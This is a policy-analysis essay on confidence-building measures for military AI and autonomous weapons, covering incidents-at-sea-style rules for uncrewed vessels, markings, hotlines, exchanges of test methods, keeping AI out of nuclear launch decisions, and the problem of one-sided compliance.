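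### Rules for encounters at sea and in the air

During the 1960s, Soviet and American warships regularly harassed each other. In May 1967, the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The two navies responded with the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which required captains to keep well clear of each other, signal their intentions and refrain from mock attacks, such as pointing guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side could have or where they could sail. Officers from both navies met every year to go through complaints.

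*AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) proposed a similar agreement for autonomous craft. It could set a minimum distance between craft, require a vessel that loses its link to slow down or leave, and forbid machines from firing solely because of a collision. If two uncrewed vessels met in the Taiwan Strait, these rules might prevent a collision, or at least keep one from leading to a sinking. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* also proposes that countries give notice of exercises involving autonomous systems. This measure is modelled on the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

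Cheating would show on radar and video, so nobody would need to see the boats' code to detect it. A boat that reportedly malfunctions every month is either being used to break the rules or unfit for use, and the other side could raise the problem at the annual meeting.

China is the country most likely to object. In 2014 it agreed with the United States on voluntary rules for encounters between ships, and the two later added rules for aircraft, but both sets were written for ships and aircraft controlled by their crews. Chinese officials tend to see such rules as making it safer for American forces to operate near China's coast. In 2023 China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, said that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

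The 1972 agreement could not settle that kind of dispute either. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow denied that the American ships had a right to be there. Still, the agreement survived the incident and the Cold War.

### Markings and hotlines

A light, flag or radio signal could show that a vessel has no crew. A captain who noticed it would know not to expect an answer by radio, and would be less likely to read an odd manoeuvre as a threat. Anyone close enough could check whether a marked vessel had no crew. Its level of autonomy would be much harder to check, so a marking for autonomy would be of little use.

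Naval commanders have a reason to object to marking uncrewed vessels. Lin-Greenberg's experiments suggest that governments retaliate less for a lost drone, so an enemy could use the markings to pick the vessels that are safest to attack or steal. In December 2016, a Chinese navy crew seized an uncrewed American underwater glider near the Philippines, then returned it five days later after a protest. An agreement on markings would therefore need a rule that an uncrewed vessel still belongs to the state that sent it.

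A hotline could stop an accident from escalating by letting one government quickly tell the other that a machine had fired without orders. It places no restrictions on either government, and it usually fails because one of them doesn't answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon. A government could also lie about an accident. Sharing the machine's records would make its account more believable, but would also reveal something about how the machine works.

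Berkowitz reports that it is unclear which incidents the new US–China channel for AI incidents would cover or what each side would have to report. Treasury Secretary Bessent led the American side, while the armed forces are to have their own arrangement. A shot from an autonomous boat could fall under either arrangement, and officials should not have to work out whom to call during a crisis.

### Exchanges on testing

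Even rivals would prefer each other's weapons not to go off by mistake. In the 1960s American officials publicly described the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would fit similar ones. Governments could likewise share their methods for testing military AI, such as how they check that a drone stops when it loses contact, without revealing the results for any particular weapon. REAIM's A Coruña document suggests that governments exchange their methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, and arrange visits where security allows.

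Exchanging test methods might reduce accidents caused by ignorance, but not those caused by haste. A government could describe excellent tests and never run them, and nobody outside would know until something went wrong. The other side would lose little from this, since it had shared only its methods. Security officials may object that good test methods help a rival build better weapons. This concern is serious for tests of accuracy but weaker for tests of whether a weapon can be switched off.

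### Keeping AI out of launch decisions

The *Rome Declaration*, published by British Pugwash, a group of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, calls for a treaty that would bar automated systems from making the final decision to launch nuclear weapons. The treaty would prevent a machine from retaliating against a false alarm, but a program could still mislead the president. Most nuclear-armed states already say that people will keep control of their nuclear weapons, but Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) find in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that states have not defined which actions must stay under human oversight.

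Nuclear-armed states are also unwilling to be held to it. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

Cheating would be almost impossible to detect, since the evidence would be inside a country's most secret network. Spies or defectors might reveal it, but perhaps years later. But leaders have little reason to cheat, because few want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has more reason to.

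Horowitz and Scharre also suggested banning uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. Outsiders could check compliance more easily, because they can sometimes see a new vehicle in tests or in port. Russia would object, since it is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo.

Governments can also act alone. APLN's *Networks Statement on Nuclear Fail Safe* (2026), from a group of nuclear policy networks, recommends that each nuclear-armed state review its own safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised use. These reviews require no negotiation or verification, and fixing a fault in one country's warning system makes both that country and its rival safer.

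### Would limits bind only the side that keeps them?

The main objection to such agreements is that an honest government would obey them while a dishonest one gained an advantage. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made this argument in 2021 against a treaty on autonomous weapons, and there is some historical evidence for it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Democracies may also find it harder to cheat, because courts, journalists and legislatures can expose them.

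The risk of undetected cheating is a strong argument against a ban on autonomous weapons or targeting software. If the United States gave them up and China secretly kept them, American forces could be at a serious disadvantage before anyone found out. The argument is much weaker against limits that a country would want to keep anyway. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention, because it thought it could do without them. Similarly, an American drone boat that does not fire after a collision protects the United States from an unwanted war, whatever Chinese boats do.

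Some rules do disadvantage the country that follows them, since a rival can exploit a boat that always gives way. Governments can reduce that disadvantage by making such rules conditional. For instance, the United States could announce that its vessels will stay 500 metres away from Chinese vessels as long as Chinese vessels do the same. If China broke the rule, American commanders would notice within days and could stop following it, having lost little.

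Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a similar sequence for AI in general at the UN Security Council in September. Roytburg reports that Amodei wanted governments to start with small agreements that everyone could accept, then build ways to verify each other's commitments. For military AI, the first step could be a short list of incidents that Washington and Beijing would report through their new channel, such as an autonomous weapon firing without orders or an armed drone losing contact near the other side's forces. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
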